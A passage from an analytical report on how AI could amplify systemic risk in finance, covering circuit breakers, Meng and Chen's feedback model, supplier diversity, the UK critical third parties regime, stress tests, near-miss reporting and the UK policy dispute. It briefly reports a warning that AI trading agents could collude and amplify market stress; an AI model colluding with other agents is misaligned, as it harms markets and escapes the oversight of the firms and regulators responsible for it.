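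Intervention may be less able to prevent shared failures outside the main exchanges. Adrian, in a paper for the ECB's 2026 forum on central banking, warns that AI could bring fast automated trading to markets where investors deal privately with each other. Circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective there, because these markets are fragmented and may have no central exchange that can pause trading.

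Some automatic controls are hard to classify as either monitoring or prevention. A payment cap enforced by the bank operates while the agent is running, but it makes larger payments impossible rather than detecting them, which is closer to what Nagaraj and Lee mean by prevention. Their case against relying on monitoring is therefore compatible with the hard limits that trading firms already use.

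Nagaraj and Lee also consider deliberate attacks. When many firms share a model, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them, so the reward grows with the number of firms but the effort of finding the flaw does not. Better detection may lead the attacker to concentrate on irreversible harm, which detection cannot stop. Nagaraj and Lee find that each firm will also spend too little on prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others. The same externality made a firm in the earlier stopping example wait too long.

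Their main recommendation is to limit shared dependence on any single foundation model, but they do not estimate how strict the limit should be.

### Limiting similarity or limiting dependence

Regulators could try to make firms' AI systems less similar or to reduce firms' dependence on them. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (not the European report of the same name), built a model in which both similarity and dependence matter. In the model, AI-driven investors receive signals that share some errors. Their predictions move prices and affect the companies being predicted, and developers then retrain the systems on data those predictions have changed. Human investors who rely on AI lose skill.

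The strength of the feedback, r, is:

r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ (phi) is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ (rho) is the similarity of their signals, β (beta) is how strongly predictions feed back into what they predict, and λ′ (lambda prime) is how far an order moves the price. Losses in extreme events are multiplied by 1/(1 − r). The earlier cascade formula has the same form, but the cause there was falling prices that forced borrowers to sell. In this model, similar signals alone make prices more volatile, but they multiply losses only if predictions also feed back (β > 0).

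Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The next table shows how the result changes if one estimate is wrong, holding λ′ fixed for simplicity.

| Assumption | r | Increase in extreme losses |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen's estimates | 0.15 to 0.35 | 18% to 54% |
| Half as many institutions use AI (φ = 0.35) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 8% to 21% |
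| Signals are more alike (ρ = 0.90) | 0.23 to 0.53 | 29% to 111% |
| Feedback is twice as strong (β = 0.56) | 0.30 to 0.70 | 43% to 233% |

All three estimates are uncertain. Meng and Chen infer φ from trends in the similarity of institutions' shareholdings, rather than by counting the institutions that let AI choose their trades. They estimate β from how long gaps between prices and underlying values last, and acknowledge that this does not establish cause. They also simulate individual investors, but mainly to check that the calibration is consistent, so the simulations are not independent evidence for these percentages.

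In the formula, limiting the share of institutions that use AI has the same immediate effect as limiting the similarity of their signals, because the two appear only multiplied together, both in r and in the model's equation for price impact. Halving either one reduces r by the same amount.

The two policies have different effects over time. If regulators limit only similarity, people can still lose the skill to invest without AI. Meng and Chen show that this loss can keep a market dependent on AI, because institutions that want to return to human judgement find that it has deteriorated. Limiting dependence early would preserve the skill but give up more of AI's benefits, since even a fund with an unusual and useful system would have to use it less. Meng and Chen add that the causes affect each other, so a rule aimed at one would change the others too.

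Meng and Chen's evidence comes from US institutions' quarterly reports of their shareholdings from 2013 to 2024. Among the institutions they classed as AI-driven, the spread of returns was only 1.08 times as wide in stressed markets as in calm ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the others, it was 1.41 times as wide. Meng and Chen take this as a sign that AI-driven institutions make the same errors in stressed markets as in calm ones. However, quarterly reports cannot capture a crash that lasts minutes, they leave out bets against shares, and the period contains few crises.

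The model also treats market depth in a puzzling way. A smaller price impact makes r larger, which Meng and Chen attribute to an erosion of market depth. But by their own definition, a smaller price impact means a deeper market, in which investors can sell more without moving the price, and in the cascade formula greater depth weakens the feedback. This inconsistency makes their percentages a poor basis for setting a limit on AI use, although the idea that lost skills are hard to recover does not depend on them.

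### Different models and suppliers

Using different models can keep one fault from affecting every firm, though it does not reduce the number of faults. Suppose 100 funds use one model, which has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. If they switch to four equally reliable models with unrelated faults, with 25 funds on each, the chance of a serious fault in at least one model rises to about 4%, but each fault affects only 25 funds. On average, one fund a year is affected in both cases. The switch is worthwhile if 100 funds selling together do more than four times as much damage as 25, which is likely when market makers have limited capacity.

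Different models can still have the same faults, as Wang and Saxena's test with a fake headline showed. Regulators would need to test whether models fail on the same inputs, as well as counting suppliers.

Diversity in models and suppliers is also expensive. A fund that has to use the fourth-best model may earn less, and a bank that keeps two suppliers has to test, secure and monitor both. A small supplier may also have weaker security than a large one. Firms will probably choose too little diversity by themselves, because each firm bears these drawbacks while the benefit of a more varied market goes mainly to others.

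A firm gets more of the benefit itself when it prepares for outages. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, after recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, the Bank said financial institutions should avoid relying on one provider of critical software. A second supplier lets a bank keep serving its customers if the first fails. But if many banks choose the same backup, they could overload it or share its faults during an outage.

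### Oversight of critical suppliers

A bank may lack the bargaining power to get a large AI supplier to explain how it tests its updates. A regulator that supervises the supplier directly can ask on behalf of every bank. The UK created this kind of supervision with its Critical Third Parties Regime, under which the Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England and the FCA published the detailed rules in November 2024.

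In an April 2026 letter published by the Bank of England, Breeden wrote that the Treasury had not yet designated any supplier and was still gathering evidence. In October, the chancellor asked the Financial Policy Committee to monitor the regime and the risk of many firms relying on the same suppliers, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

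The regime is better suited to outages than to errors shared by many firms. Breeden described its purpose as managing the risks when a supplier's services fail or are disrupted. Everyone notices when a model goes offline, but if it keeps running and misreads company accounts, its service has not been disrupted in the ordinary sense. Supervisors could address this by asking suppliers to test new versions on financial tasks and release them to a few firms first. If only 5% of firms received an update in its first week, a fault would affect few firms before the supplier could withdraw the update.

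This would delay improvements, including security fixes. Designation also raises suppliers' costs, which they may pass on to customers. Firms might even take designation as a mark of quality and crowd towards the designated suppliers, although it is meant to manage the risk of depending on them.

### System-wide stress tests

An ordinary stress test checks whether one firm could survive a crisis. A system-wide test collects many firms' planned responses to the same crisis and adds them up. For example, ten funds might each plan to sell £100 million of bonds in a day, correctly estimating that buyers would normally take £300 million. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together the funds would need buyers for £1 billion of bonds.

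The Bank of England used this approach in its System-Wide Exploratory Scenario, which covered about 50 firms, and published the final results in 2024. After the first round, the Bank told firms how their combined actions would affect markets and asked them to respond again. In the October letter, the chancellor asked the committee to build on the exercise.

In a version for AI, the regulator could give each firm's actual trading system the same invented news and prices, then compare the orders. This would show whether systems from different suppliers all sold, which no firm could learn by testing only its own. The regulator could then remove ten systems from the simulated market to see how using their kill switches would affect everyone else.

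But a system may not behave in a test as it would in a real market. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* quotes Breeden raising this problem for AI models in general. The results would also become outdated when firms changed their models. The test would take months of specialists' time. If the regulator published too much, firms might all adopt the same fix and become more alike.

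### Shared monitoring and near-miss reporting

Pooling data can reveal a pattern too faint for any one firm to see. Suppose each of 100 firms sells half a standard deviation more than its daily average. No firm would notice such a small change, but if the firms' ordinary trading is unrelated, their total sales would be five standard deviations above normal, which would be hard to miss.

The advantage shrinks when firms normally trade alike. If their daily sales have a correlation of 0.1, the same change puts the total only 1.5 standard deviations above normal, which happens by chance about one day in 15. This follows from the shared-error formula given earlier. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that adding monitors cannot reduce the rate of missed problems below a certain minimum.

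Central monitoring would require firms to hand over confidential trades and details of their models, which would make the database valuable to thieves. It would also need someone with the authority to act on a warning, because a regulator without that authority could see a cascade developing but couldn't stop it.

Under near-miss reporting, a firm that catches an error before it does harm tells the regulator, which warns other firms that use the same system. Suppose a fault in a shared model has an independent 1% chance of appearing at each firm on any given day. A single firm would wait 100 days on average to see it, but among 100 firms the first case would appear in less than two days on average.

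In October 2026, the FCA's Rusu called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority, according to Legal 500. The FCA has decided to extend its incident rules to significant near-misses, which gives firms a reason to report events that caused them no losses. Knight Capital did not learn the wider lesson from its smaller error in 2011, but another firm that heard about it might have.

Firms may keep quiet about a fault if they think reporting it will lead to a fine. A rule that protects firms that report promptly would help, but it must not excuse a firm that ignores the same fault twice. Too many minor reports would cause alert fatigue at the regulator, as too many alerts do on a trading desk.

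The worst faults may occur without warning. If one fake headline triggers an error at every firm in the same second, firms have no earlier near-miss to report. A warning can also cause the problem described at the start of this section. If a regulator told 100 firms at noon that their shared model was faulty, they might all switch it off at 12:01, and the market could lose most of its buyers. It would be better for the regulator to state how serious the fault was and let firms move to tested fallbacks in stages, unless the model was already doing severe damage.

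### The dispute over UK policy

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for what it called a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. The committee said this exposed the public to "potential serious harm", and its chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not believe the financial sector was prepared for a major AI-related incident, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*.

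The committee recommended stress tests specifically for AI and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. In her reply on 1 April, Breeden rejected the "wait and see" description. She pointed to the Bank's principles on managing model risk, its surveys, its meetings with firms and its work with the AI Consortium. She also said the Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

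The Bank and the committee were partly using the phrase differently. The Bank showed that it was actively studying the problem, but most of the work it listed was analysis, monitoring or guidance. The committee wanted firms and suppliers to face specific tests and duties.

Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was instead preparing AI scenarios for its broader stress tests and for tests of firms' cyber defences and operations. Its simulations of trading agents could show which designs are dangerous, but not how actual firms' systems would respond to the same shock.

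The Bank argued for patience on the grounds that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. Hall had made a similar point to the same parliamentary committee in October 2025, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said that the Bank's job at that point was to monitor whether risks were growing as expected and whether it had missed any. If it found a concern, it would usually approach the firms first and then the regulators.

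That order works if a problem develops over months. It is less suitable if firms adopt agents quickly, and Breeden wrote in her letter that risks could increase rapidly. In June, she asked whether rules that treat all technologies alike were still enough. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported this as the first time she had signalled a need for rules specific to AI, though her wording was less firm.

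Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. Even so, Hall treated delegation to AI agents as an old problem and called for good governance under existing rules rather than new ones. In 2024, he had warned that heads of trading would have to answer for their AI systems.

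His approach has a practical advantage, because regulators can apply existing rules now, without having to define AI or rewrite the definition each year.

A paper published by the Kansas City Fed argues that AI agents represent the world in a radically different way from people, so delegating to them is not just a modern version of the old problem of delegating to people.

Shared failures pose a harder problem for Hall's approach, even if agents are no stranger than employees. If 100 funds each make a small, lawful sale, every manager can show that their own sale was reasonable. Holding each manager accountable for their own sale makes no one responsible for the total. Hall's defenders could reply that regulators already have powers over the whole system, including stress tests and the critical suppliers regime, and should use those before asking for more. That reply is less convincing because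 the Treasury has not designated any suppliers.

Cecchetti and colleagues, the scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, favour broader changes. They propose reviewing rules on capital, liquidity, circuit breakers and market abuse, and requiring labels on financial products that use AI. They also want suppliers and users of AI to bear some of the losses it causes, and supervisors to have more expert staff and better technology. Agreeing on these proposals would take longer than enforcing existing rules, and firms would pass some of the cost on to customers.

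Some interventions do not depend on predicting what AI will do. In the earlier example of leveraged funds, lenders required the funds' own money to make up at least a fifth of their holdings, so each £1 of losses forced £4 of sales. If the requirement were a quarter, each £1 of losses would force £3 of sales. With the same holdings, k would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and an initial price fall of 2% would grow to 5% instead of 10%. The limit would reduce the damage whether the initial fall came from an AI error, a human error or genuine bad news. It would also reduce the funds' profits in every ordinary year and leave them less money to buy when prices are low.
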